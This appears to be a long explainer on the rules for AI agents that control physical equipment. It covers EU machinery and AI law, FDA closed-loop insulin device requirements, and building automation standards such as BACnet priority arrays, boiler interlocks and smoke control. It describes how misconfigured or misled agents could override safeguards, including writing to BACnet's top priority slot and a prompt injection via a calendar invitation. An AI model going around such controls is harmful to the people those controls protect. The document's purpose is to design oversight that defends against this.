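The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on high-risk AI systems. These include any AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product requires outside assessment. A learning safety system in a machine would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

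The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of this overlap in July 2026. It moved machinery to a list of products to which the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. This change remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards.

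| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as lifts |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

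For up to 18 months, machines with learning safety systems will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules, including those in Annex III on connections, control logic and network failures, but they may not have to meet the additional AI requirements.

The 2026 regulation also changed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the preamble, systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance have no safety function. An agent intended only to save energy at a waterworks would therefore not meet the purpose test.

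The agent could still qualify because of what happens when it fails. If it directly controls a chlorine pump and nothing else limits the dose, its failure could poison people. With an independent limit on the dose, the same failure would only waste chlorine or stop the pump. The preamble leaves some room for argument, but the definition gives owners another reason to install protection that works without the agent.

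### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance for operational technology with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice for critical infrastructure owners and has no legal force, but it covers language models and agents more directly than the functional safety standards do.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. They define safety as functional safety, so the warning concerns decisions such as whether to shut down a reactor. It doesn't rule out an agent that adjusts setpoints while a separate system decides when to shut down.

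The agencies advise limiting such an agent's active control without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human involvement. They also cite delays in the AI's response as a reason to involve a person, but involving a person usually slows a decision, so fast processes still need automatic protection.

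The agencies recommend that owners be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, which requires the supplier's cooperation. They recommend negotiating control over when AI features are on or off, and asking whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. They also recommend first checking whether an established technology would do the job. If a timetable can lower a warehouse's temperature every night, the owner may not need an agent.

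The agencies' advice on networks is the hardest to reconcile with agent control. They prefer plants to push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. An agent that only reads or advises fits this pattern, but one that changes setpoints needs a way to send commands in. The agencies also accept designs that use an intermediary. For example, a gateway inside the plant could collect proposed setpoints from an outside server every 15 minutes, check them and pass on only the acceptable ones. The plant would then open each connection itself, and an intruder who took over the agent could propose a setpoint but couldn't log in to a controller.

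## What do medical device rules require?

US medical device rules list what an insulin pump must guarantee to another company's controller. The pump must check which controller is connected, confirm commands, keep treatment safe when the connection fails and store a log. A dose within the pump's limits can still kill someone who hasn't eaten, so the rules also require clinical evidence for the controller and tested accuracy for the glucose sensor. The FDA, the US regulator, has no specific rules yet for language-model agents that operate medical devices.

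### Intended use and risk class

A manufacturer states what a device is for, who will use it and under what conditions. This is the device's *intended use*, and the FDA assesses the device only for that use. If a pump is intended to deliver insulin at rates the patient sets, letting an agent set the rates is a new use, even though the pump is the same.

Intended use also determines whether software counts as a medical device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers whether software supports a health professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can check the basis for a recommendation. An agent that suggests an insulin dose to a doctor may therefore fall outside the device rules, but the same agent would almost certainly fall within them if it sent the dose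 straight to a pump.

Devices belong to class I (low risk), class II (moderate) or class III (high). A new type of device starts in class III by law, whatever its risk, and needs the FDA's approval before sale. The FDA can move it to class II if *special controls* (requirements written for that type of device) give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Other manufacturers can then use a simpler procedure, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

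### Closed-loop devices and IEC 60601-1-10

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that take measurements from a patient and adjust treatment automatically. For example, a ventilator might supply more oxygen when a finger sensor shows that the patient's blood contains too little. The guidance isn't binding and gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, but in it the FDA asks manufacturers that use machine learning to describe the model, the training and the patients who supplied the data.

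The FDA recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, or an equivalent method. The manufacturer specifies how quickly the controller reaches its target, how far it overshoots and how closely it then stays there. The manufacturer also analyses what could disturb the controller and designs a fallback, alarms and a log.

A patient is harder to model than a tank of water because the same dose affects two people differently, and it affects one person differently after a meal, during an illness or at another time of day. The bodily state that determines the response can change every few hours, and nobody can see it. The FDA therefore wants designers to consider worst-case patients as well as typical ones.

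**Sensors.** A sensor that is accurate enough for a bedside screen may not be accurate enough for a closed loop. Many sensors also measure a substitute for the quantity that matters. In newborns, a clip on the skin estimates the oxygen level that a blood test would measure directly, so the manufacturer should find out how much the two readings can differ. The manufacturer should also allow for delays, drift and interference from sources such as electrical surgical tools.

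**Actuators.** The FDA recommends testing a pump's accuracy over periods no longer than the interval between the controller's decisions. A pump that is accurate over a whole day could still deliver nothing for ten minutes and then catch up, which would mislead a controller that revises the dose every five minutes.

The suggested delivery limits include one on the total given over time, counting medicine that the body has received but not yet responded to. Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a man's blood glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). His glucose is 200 and the target is 120, so the controller gives him 2 units. A few minutes later the reading is still 200. A controller that ignored the first dose would give another 2 units, and his glucose would fall to 40, low enough to make him lose consciousness. Heat already on its way caused the same problem in the hot-water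 tank, but the delay there was two minutes rather than the hours insulin takes.

The FDA uses a disconnected sensor as an example of when a device needs a fallback. The device can keep delivering medicine at a predetermined rate while it alerts the user and shows the reason, the amount of medicine delivered so far and the recent vital signs. Before automation resumes, the device should prompt the user for any treatment they gave in the meantime, because that treatment also counts towards the limits.

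**Testing.** Manufacturers can't test every dangerous situation on people or animals, so the FDA accepts simulated patients as part of the evidence. The patient model used for testing will generally be more detailed than the one used to design the controller. Manufacturers should compare the testing model's predictions with data not used to develop it. They can also connect the real hardware to a simulated patient, which reveals delays and mechanical limits that don't show up in a pure simulation.

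The guidance warns of complacency and loss of skill, and also that a closed-loop device can hide a patient's decline. If a patient is bleeding internally, a device that controls blood pressure may keep raising the drug dose. The pressure stays normal, so the pressure alarm never sounds. The device should therefore show how much it is delivering and warn the user as it approaches its limits. An agent in a building could similarly hide a failing pump by running it harder.

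If a manufacturer relies on the user to recognise danger and step in, the FDA wants test results showing that this is adequate protection. The same expectation would make sense for an owner who relies on a person to approve an agent's commands.

### Sensor, controller and pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Without it, their blood glucose rises and they can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, which is life-threatening. Too much insulin can make their glucose dangerously low. An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor worn on the body, a controller that calculates doses and a pump that delivers them. The FDA has a separate device type for each part, all in class II, so different companies can make the parts.

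| Part | Section of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) | First device, and year of classification | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor | 21 CFR 862.1355 | Dexcom G6, 2018 | Accuracy within numerical limits |
| Controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 | Tandem's Control-IQ, 2019 | Clinical evidence for its intended use |
| Pump | 21 CFR 880.5730 | Tandem's t:slim X2, 2019 | Safe response to an outside controller |

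The glucose sensor has the most exact requirements. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires the manufacturer to compare the sensor's readings with laboratory blood tests. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL in adults, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 70% are within 15% of the laboratory value and more than 99% are within 40%. The sensor may never read below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70. Gaps in its data must also be short enough that connected devices can still work as intended.

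These limits still allow some large errors. A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, so if 1% of them were off by more than 40%, there would be about three such errors a day. The controller has to handle them, for example by comparing each reading with the previous ones.

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data from the people and situations the controller is meant for. Unless the FDA agrees to an alternative, the controller may take readings only from a sensor of the type above and send commands only to a pump of the matching type. Its manufacturer must also agree with the makers of the connected devices on who will handle complaints and investigate accidents. Such an agreement would help with the problem at Argonne, where each supplier might assume that another provides a check.

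The controller can be separate software and still run on the pump. The Omnipod 5's dosing program is on the pump worn on the body. The FDA (2025) cleared the latest version of this controller in December. A product summary on the website of Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, describes a Medtronic controller built into a compatible pump's firmware. Dosing doesn't depend on a phone in either design.

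### What the pump must guarantee

The special controls in the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) read much like a list of eligibility criteria.

| Guarantee | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Secure pairing | The pump authenticates the devices that connect to it |
| Confirmed delivery | The pump receives, carries out and confirms commands |
| Limits | The pump keeps operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds |
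| Shared state | The pump reports its battery level, remaining medicine, status and errors |
| Lost contact | Treatment stays safe during and after an interruption, for example at a preprogrammed rate |
| Log | The pump stores deliveries, commands, confirmations, faults, alarms and changes in connection |
| Disclosure | The manufacturer has a procedure for sharing the interface specification and checking that others have implemented it correctly |

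The label must also give the lowest and highest delivery rates, the smallest step between doses, and the longest time before the pump detects a blockage. For continuous delivery, it must describe both the typical accuracy and the worst accuracy found in testing. A controller's designer needs the worst-case figure, but few of the interfaces described earlier would provide it.

The disclosure rule requires more than the Model Hardware Standard did when its preview began, but the pump's manufacturer doesn't have to publish its specification.

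The rule's biggest gap is that it sets no maximum dose. Ten units of insulin may be right for an adult before a large meal but could be fatal for a small child. The pump can reject a value outside its bounds, but it can't detect whether the patient has eaten. If a badly designed agent managed to pair with the pump, it could therefore give an overdose using only valid commands.

The special controls also don't require a second glucose sensor. If the only sensor reads too high, the controller gives too much insulin, and a dose check that uses the same reading won't catch the error. This arrangement would fail the tests of independence for an interlock, yet the FDA once demanded a hardware interlock for the Therac-25. But the FDA weighs benefits against risks, and people who dose their own insulin already risk a mistake every day. An agent that saves energy in a boiler room offers no comparable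 benefit to offset its risk.

### A night on which the sensor fails

Suppose a woman's pump is programmed to deliver 0.8 units an hour overnight, and one unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL.

1. At 1:45, her glucose is 160 and rising, so the controller raises the rate to 1.4 units an hour.
2. At 2:00, the sensor comes loose and the readings stop.
3. The controller waits 20 minutes, because short gaps are common. The higher rate adds 0.2 units in that time, enough to lower her glucose by 8.
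4. At 2:20, the pump returns to 0.8 units an hour, records the lost contact and sounds an alarm.
5. She sleeps through the alarm and receives the same insulin as from an ordinary pump.
6. At 7:00, she replaces the sensor and enters the dose she took by hand for breakfast. The controller takes over again once the new sensor is ready.

If the pump had kept the last command until 7:00, it would have delivered 3 extra units, which could have lowered her glucose from 160 to 40. If it had switched off, she would have had no insulin for five hours and might have begun to develop ketoacidosis. The safe state is therefore a modest insulin rate that she and her doctor chose in advance, which the pump can deliver without the sensor or the controller.

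A false reading is more dangerous than a missing one because it doesn't trigger the fallback. If the sensor showed 220 mg/dL when a sleeping patient's glucose was 120, a controller aiming for 120 might give 2.5 units of insulin and bring her down to 20. The accuracy requirements make such an error unlikely, and limits on total delivery could reduce the dose. But the low-glucose alarm uses the same sensor, so it might not sound. A finger-prick test would reveal the error, but she would have to wake up to do one.

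### Clinical trials and routine use

The main trial of Control-IQ is *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019). It assigned 112 people to the closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and sensor without closed-loop control. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent slightly less time below 70 mg/dL.

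Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, and one person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis. But 112 people using the system for six months add up to only 56 years of use. By the rule of thumb for failure-free testing, that rules out only rates higher than about one severe low-glucose episode per 19 years of use. The trial is good evidence that the system improves control, but it was too small to provide more than weak evidence about rare accidents.

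Breton and Kovatchev, who helped develop the controller, analysed a year of data from 9,010 users in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (2021). Users' median time in range rose from 63.6% before they started using the controller to 73.6% afterwards, and the improvement lasted all year. The study had no comparison group and left out people who gave up early. Still, the gain is close to the trial's, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on close attention from trial staff.

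The worst documented problem with this system came from a phone app that displays data from the t:slim X2 pump and, according to MedTech Dive, can also order doses of insulin. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that after an update in February 2024, the app could crash repeatedly, with the phone's operating system restarting it each time. Each cycle increased Bluetooth traffic, which could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

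The recall covered 85,863 devices. By 15 April there were 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. Tandem released a corrected version in March, but Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged in August that some customers still had the problem, and another version followed on 20 August.

The app caused harm without sending a wrong dose, by using up the power the pump needed for its main task. Once the battery is empty, the pump can't deliver even its fallback rate. An agent that requested the pump's status every second could also drain the battery. The pump's special controls cover invalid data and lost contact but don't mention excessive traffic. A device should therefore also limit how often anything may contact it and keep enough power in reserve for its safe state.

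### Patients who build their own controllers

Some people with diabetes built automated insulin systems before any company sold one. They connected a sensor and a pump to a small computer or phone that ran free software written by other patients. Certain old Medtronic pumps were popular for this because they accepted wireless commands without properly checking who had sent them. In June 2019, the FDA warned that a stranger nearby could use the same weakness to change a pump's settings, and Medtronic recalled the affected models.

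The strongest argument for self-built controllers is that they work. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 97 children and adults to use either an open-source system or a pump and sensor without it. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the open-source system and fell from 58% to 55% without it. Neither group had any severe low-glucose episodes or ketoacidosis. Supporters add that anyone can inspect the code, and that patients would have gone years without the benefit if they had waited for a commercial product.

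People in a trial get suitable equipment, training and help, which someone assembling a system at home may not have. In May 2019, the FDA described a patient whose unauthorised software misread the signal from an approved sensor and passed the wrong values to an automated dosing system. The patient needed treatment for an insulin overdose. If an update to a home-built system goes wrong, no manufacturer has a duty to collect reports and warn every user. Adults may accept these risks for themselves, but parents who build a system for a child accept them on the child's behalf.

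The overdose and the pumps' security flaws both arose in the connections between devices, which the rules for the three device types now cover. The trial suggests that the dosing software was not the weak point. In January 2023, the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a controller developed from one of the patients' own apps, so software that began as open source can still go through formal assessment.

### Updates approved in advance

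A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Citeline's *Full Speed Ahead* explains that a *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get approval in advance for changes it expects to make. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. The FDA has issued final guidance on plans for devices that use AI, and one of its priorities for 2026 is to finalise its guidance for devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

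For example, the maker of an insulin controller might plan to adjust how strongly it reacts to rising glucose. The plan could allow changes of up to 10%, require a test on a fixed set of simulated patients, and forbid any version that increases the time glucose is below 70 mg/dL. If a 5% change met these requirements, the maker could release it without a new FDA submission. A 20% change would need a new submission, as would a version for children younger than those the FDA has cleared it for.

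This handles updates better than discarding all earlier evidence, but it works only for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance, which may not include a provider's update to a language model. The tests must also cover more than the main function. Testing only the accuracy of doses would not have revealed the battery problem before Tandem updated its app.

### Language-model agents

The FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI on 18 August 2026. The FDA states on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. Covington reports that the FDA discusses agents in the paper but suggests no separate framework for them. The FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human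 review.

The FDA's discussion paper ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting fully autonomously (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin already ranks as high risk, even though a person still has to follow it (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). An agent that changed the dose on a pump by itself would rank higher.

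According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA doubts in its paper that conventional testing will be enough, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample. The agency proposes testing a set of skills instead, much as doctors are examined. For agents, these include planning within a safety envelope, recognising when a tool has failed, and stopping for a person before an irreversible action. The test would cover the finished device rather than the model alone, so protections built into a pump could presumably count in its favour.

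The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells its services to companies seeking clearance, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of a model. Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to do this. The reluctance is justified for an agent that controls a pump, because monitoring can find a fault too late. User reports exposed the fault in Tandem's app within weeks, but people had already been hurt.

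In December 2025, the FDA cleared a language-model function with a more cautious design. It comes from UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between appointments, and it works under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, the language model talks to the patient, while a fixed protocol of conventional rules determines the treatment.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. Until then, an agent that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a pump fits the existing definition of a controller. Its maker would need clinical data on that agent, a secure way to update it, and evidence that patients stay safe when it loses contact. A general-purpose agent whose provider can change the model without notice would have trouble meeting the first two requirements. Even if the pump met all of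 its own requirements, it might not be allowed to take the agent's commands.

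## What do building automation rules require?

Separate building rules cover the boiler, smoke control equipment, lifts and individual controls, and each keeps some functions away from the energy management software that an agent would normally use. None of the main rules certifies the control system as a whole, and few safety rules apply to the energy management software itself. The network it shares with other equipment may rank competing commands, but the ranking doesn't establish who sent a command or whether it makes sense.

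### A separate rule for each part

Suppose an agent runs the energy management software of an office tower.

| Part | Main rules | What the agent may do | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room controls | IEC 60730 | Change the target temperature | Cut-offs that prevent overheating |
| Boiler | ASME CSD-1, NFPA 85, state codes | Ask for cooler or warmer water | The high limit, the flame monitor and the reset |
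| Fans shared with smoke control | UL 864, NFPA 72, NFPA 92 | Set the speed on ordinary days | The fans during a fire |
| Lifts | EN 81-20, ASME A17.1 | Request a floor | The door contacts, the brake and the fire recall |

IEC 60730 is the international standard for automatic electrical controls such as thermostats, timers and water valves. It also covers controls that people operate from a computer or phone, and building automation, according to the IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022). The standard sorts control functions into three classes. Most of the examples below come from the chip maker Renesas, and the explosion example is from Microchip's *Background Information*.

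| Class | Purpose of the function | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody relies on it for safety | Room thermostat, lighting controller, timer |
| B | Prevents unsafe operation | Thermal cut-off, door lock of a washing machine |
| C | Prevents special hazards, such as explosions | Automatic burner control |

A class depends on what happens when the function fails. Unlike a SIL, it doesn't set a failure rate. The IEC (2001) requires protective software in household appliances to be class B if its failure is hazardous only together with another fault, and class C if its failure is hazardous by itself.

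In an electric water heater, for example, one program may regulate the temperature while a separate one cuts the power at 90 °C. The water then overheats only if both fail, so the cut-off belongs in class B. If a single program does both jobs and nothing else limits the temperature, that program belongs in class C. By the same logic, an agent that only chooses the target temperature can remain a class A function as long as a separate cut-off protects the heater.

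UL 60730-1, the American version of the international standard, added requirements for remotely actuated functions in its 2016 edition, according to Intertek. But the international standard doesn't address the integrity of the signals a control sends to other devices on a network, unless someone has evaluated them as part of the control system. A certified thermostat could therefore keep a room at the right temperature while sending the agent a wrong reading.

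### Boilers and the manual reset

A hot-water boiler normally has two temperature controls. The *operating control* turns off the burner at the working temperature, and the *high limit* cuts off the fuel if the water gets too hot anyway. Wisconsin's code requires both on automatically fired boilers. The manufacturer must build the high limit so that nobody can set it above the boiler's maximum temperature. *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* requires the equivalent pressure control on steam boilers to be designed so that a technician can fix or seal it at the right setting.

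Other interlocks stop the burner if the flame goes out, the water level drops or the air supply fails. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Control of power boilers* says these interlocks must act whether the main control is automatic or manual. FacilitiesNet's *Boiler Controls Keep Safety Top of Mind* says external controls cannot interfere with them. In the United States, ASME CSD-1 covers boilers up to 12.5 million Btu per hour (about 3.7 megawatts), and NFPA 85 covers larger ones. The EU's rules for gas appliances also cover safety and control devices sold separately as *fittings*, according to EUR-Lex's *Appliances burning gaseous fuels*.

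These rules make a boiler one of the better candidates for setpoint control, even though it burns fuel. The agent can lower the water temperature on a mild day, but it cannot keep gas flowing after the flame goes out.

However, a protected boiler can still leave a building without heat. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *High Limit Controls* (2005) requires a manual reset on the high limit, so once the limit trips, the boiler can't fire again until someone resets it. The National Board, an American organisation of boiler inspectors, wants the operator to find the cause before resetting it. Requiring a manual reset is right for safety, and it also stops an agent from restarting the boiler repeatedly.

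Suppose the agent means 180 °F (82 °C) but the energy management software accepts the number as 180 °C. The burner keeps running until the high limit trips at 95 °C. Nobody is hurt, but it is six o'clock on a Friday evening in January, and the staff return at seven on Monday. In the building from the earlier frost example, with −10 °C outside, the indoor temperature after those 61 hours would be

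T = −10 + 30·e^(−61/50) ≈ −1 °C

The frost thermostat can't help because the boiler is locked out. The owner therefore needs a range check to keep the mistaken setpoint from the boiler, and an alarm that reaches someone who can come in at the weekend.

### Smoke control

During a fire, fans and dampers keep smoke out of stairwells and other escape routes. Many buildings use the same fans for everyday ventilation, so an agent that slows a fan to save electricity may be operating part of the fire protection.

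UL 864 is the American product standard for fire alarm control units, and UL's *Control Units and Accessories for Fire Alarm Systems* (2024) includes smoke control in its scope. NFPA 72 covers the installation and testing of fire alarm systems, and NFPA 92 covers smoke control systems. According to the NFPA 92 committee (NFPA, 2023), laboratories other than UL may test smoke control equipment if they test to UL 864.

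A product that passes gets a *listing*, the laboratory's public confirmation that it meets the standard. Johnson Controls' *UL 864 10th Edition UUKL and ORD C100 13UUKLC Smoke Control Listing* describes one for Metasys, a system that manages whole buildings. The listing covers only certain product codes and software releases. The *Compliance Notice for ULC Norms*, a help page for another product, also restricts the computer and display settings of the operator's station. Such listings are the closest these rules come to certifying a building's control system, but they cover only its fire functions. A listing wouldn't cover an agent whose provider can change the model without notice, so the agent has to stay outside the smoke control program.

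An agent can still weaken smoke control without changing that program. Equipment used only for smoke control must test itself every week. For equipment shared with ordinary ventilation, *System Design Parameters*, from a manufacturer's manual on ManualsLib, treats normal comfort in the building as evidence that the equipment works, since people would notice a broken fan.

That assumption fails if the agent learns that one of two fans is enough in winter and leaves the other off for months. The idle fan could break without making anyone uncomfortable. Henderson, Nevada, requires annual tests of shared systems. If the fan breaks at a random time between those tests, it will stay broken for six months on average, compared with three and a half days with automatic weekly tests. A conventional program should therefore run every shared fan at full speed each week, whatever the agent commands, and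 check the airflow.

Some owners also have to test their fire systems together. *Fire Prevention Design Bulletin #0003* (2026), from the University of California, San Francisco, applies the NFPA 4 standard for these tests to fire alarms, sprinklers, smoke control, lift recall, fire doors and emergency power. Such a test can reveal that the alarm works but the fan never receives its signal. It is also a good time to check that the fire system can still control the fan while the agent is sending conflicting commands.

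### The BACnet priority array

BACnet is a widely used communication standard for building equipment. Several senders may want to control the same fan, such as a timetable, a technician and the smoke control system. For outputs like this, BACnet resolves the conflict with a *priority array*, a list of 16 slots in which 1 is the highest rank. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* and Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* describe how it works:

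1. A sender writes a value and states a priority. If it states none, the value goes into slot 16.
2. The fan's controller stores the value in that slot and leaves the other slots unchanged.
3. The fan follows the occupied slot with the lowest number.
4. A sender gives up control by writing "null", which empties the slot.
5. If all the slots are empty, the fan follows a default value set in advance.

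Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?* lists the priority slots that have a fixed purpose. Slot 1 is for manual life safety, 2 for automatic life safety, 5 for critical equipment, 6 for minimum on and off times, and 8 for a human operator. The other slots are free, and the developer usually decides who uses each one.

An agent should use one of slots 9 to 16, so that an operator can overrule it. Slot 6 then also protects motors from an agent that keeps stopping and starting them, provided someone has set the minimum on and off times. The table follows one ventilation fan through a day on which an agent, an operator and the smoke control system give it different commands.

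| Time | What happens | Occupied slots | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent writes 40% to slot 14 | 14: 40% | 40% |
| 11:00 | An operator writes 80% to slot 8 for a crowded meeting | 8: 80%, 14: 40% | 80% |
| 11:30 | The agent writes 30% to slot 14 | 8: 80%, 14: 30% | 80% |
| 12:00 | Smoke control writes 0% to slot 2 | 2: 0%, 8: 80%, 14: 30% | 0% |
| 12:10 | A firefighter writes 100% to slot 1 | 1: 100%, 2: 0%, 8: 80%, 14: 30% | 100% |
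| 13:00 | The fire system empties slots 1 and 2 after the all-clear | 8: 80%, 14: 30% | 80% |
| 14:00 | The operator empties slot 8 | 14: 30% | 30% |

Nothing the agent writes to slot 14 can affect the fan during the fire, which is the array's main purpose. But at 14:00 the fan starts following a command that is two and a half hours old. If the agent crashed at 11:31, the fan will stay at 30% until someone notices. A separate program should therefore empty the agent's slot when the agent's heartbeat stops, and the default value should be one at which the building can run safely. The agent also has to read the fan's actual speed, because its slot showed 30% while the fan was running at 80%, 0% and 100%.

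### What the priority array does not check

Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that any BACnet device or program can write to the writable properties of another device. The sender also chooses its own priority, so a badly configured agent could write to slot 1 and overrule the smoke control system. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes management software that limits each user to certain priorities, but the limit applies only to commands sent through that software. BACnet Secure Connect, a newer variant, checks the certificates of devices that join the network. This keeps out unauthorized devices but would not stop the agent, which would have a valid certificate.

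The array ranks commands by priority but does not check their values. If the agent sets a fan to 5% in a full lecture hall and no higher-priority slot is occupied, the fan runs at 5%. A range limit or a carbon dioxide sensor is needed to catch the mistake.

Physical outputs always have a priority array, but stored values such as setpoints have one only if the manufacturer chose to include it. Without one, each new command overwrites the last. An operator might set a room to 21 °C and find it back at 18 °C when the agent next updates its plan. Most agents would adjust setpoints, so this gap matters more for them than how fan commands are ranked. The owner should check that each setpoint has a priority array before promising staff that they can overrule the agent.

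**Protection inside a device.** The manual for Honeywell's 301C gas detection controller warns that a BACnet command at any of the 16 priorities overrides the device's own response to gas. If the device controlled the exhaust fan in an underground car park, an agent could write "off" at priority 16, the lowest, to save electricity at night. If a car engine then filled the garage with carbon monoxide, the controller would detect the gas but leave the fan off. The owner could prevent this by blocking BACnet commands to the fan's relay or by wiring the gas alarm directly to the fan.

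The array therefore coordinates senders that cooperate, but it would fail an interlock's independence tests. If people's lives depend on a fan, the fire or gas alarm needs a connection to that fan that doesn't pass through the shared network.

### Lifts as a pattern for agent control

Lifts have a much clearer boundary. The European standard for passenger lifts, EN 81-20, and the North American safety code, ASME A17.1, both require electrical protective devices, such as the door contacts described earlier and a switch that trips if the car moves too fast. Engineers call the series of devices the *safety chain*, and the lift stops if any of them opens.

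Several lift manufacturers sell interfaces for delivery and cleaning robots. A robot on the third floor can request a lift to the seventh, and the lift controller selects which car to send. The controller signals the robot when the car arrives, and the robot can request that the doors stay open while it enters, as a passenger would by pressing a button. The robot can't set the motor's speed, release the brake or move the car with the doors open. ASME A17.1 provides for a fire recall, in which lifts return to a designated floor and stop answering ordinary calls, including those from robots.

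This is a good pattern for other equipment because lifts already have to stay safe when passengers are careless, such as when children press every button or people block the doors. An agent that can do only what a passenger can do therefore adds little risk that the lift wasn't designed to handle.

A program could still keep a lift from everyone else by sending thousands of calls an hour. It might also send a robot to a floor that a visitor would need a key card to reach. The interface therefore needs a limit on the number of calls and the same access rules that apply to people.

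### Matter certification for home devices

Matter is a standard that lets smart-home devices from different companies work together. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, published the first version in 2022. To certify a device, a test laboratory checks that it joins a home network correctly and responds to commands as the specification requires. A certified device carries a digital certificate that lets other equipment verify its origin. The owner can decide which controllers may operate the device.

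That solves several interface problems, including units and permissions. But Matter certification doesn't replace electrical safety testing, and it can't ensure that a command makes sense in a particular home. A certified motor would still open the window if a calendar invitation misled the assistant, as in the attack described earlier.

A smart plug's certificate covers switching on and off, but not the old fan heater plugged into it. If an agent turns on the plug while a blanket is over the heater, the blanket may catch fire even if every certified part works correctly. An owner should not let an agent control a plug that powers a heater unless the heater is designed for unattended use and has its own cut-off.

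### Early trials in data centres and commercial buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended data centre cooling settings, which human operators then applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, by 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it chose actions in the cloud and discarded low-confidence ones. The data centre's own control system then checked the rest against its limits. If the AI system violated the safety limits anyway, the cooling switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time, and conventional rules then controlled the cooling.

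The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. The comparison is with past performance, so other changes at the data centres may have contributed. The announcement gives no figures on how often the protections activated, which would be more useful for judging safety.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a better comparison, in which an agent and a conventional controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days for three months at each of two sites. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept occupants equally comfortable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the site with the smaller saving as a university campus and the other as a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller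 before the trial, so it was a strong baseline.

The agent had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on their results, such as water temperatures. It could guarantee only that its commands stayed within their limits, because keeping the results within theirs depended on its own predictions. The building management system also checked each action and could change it before passing it on.

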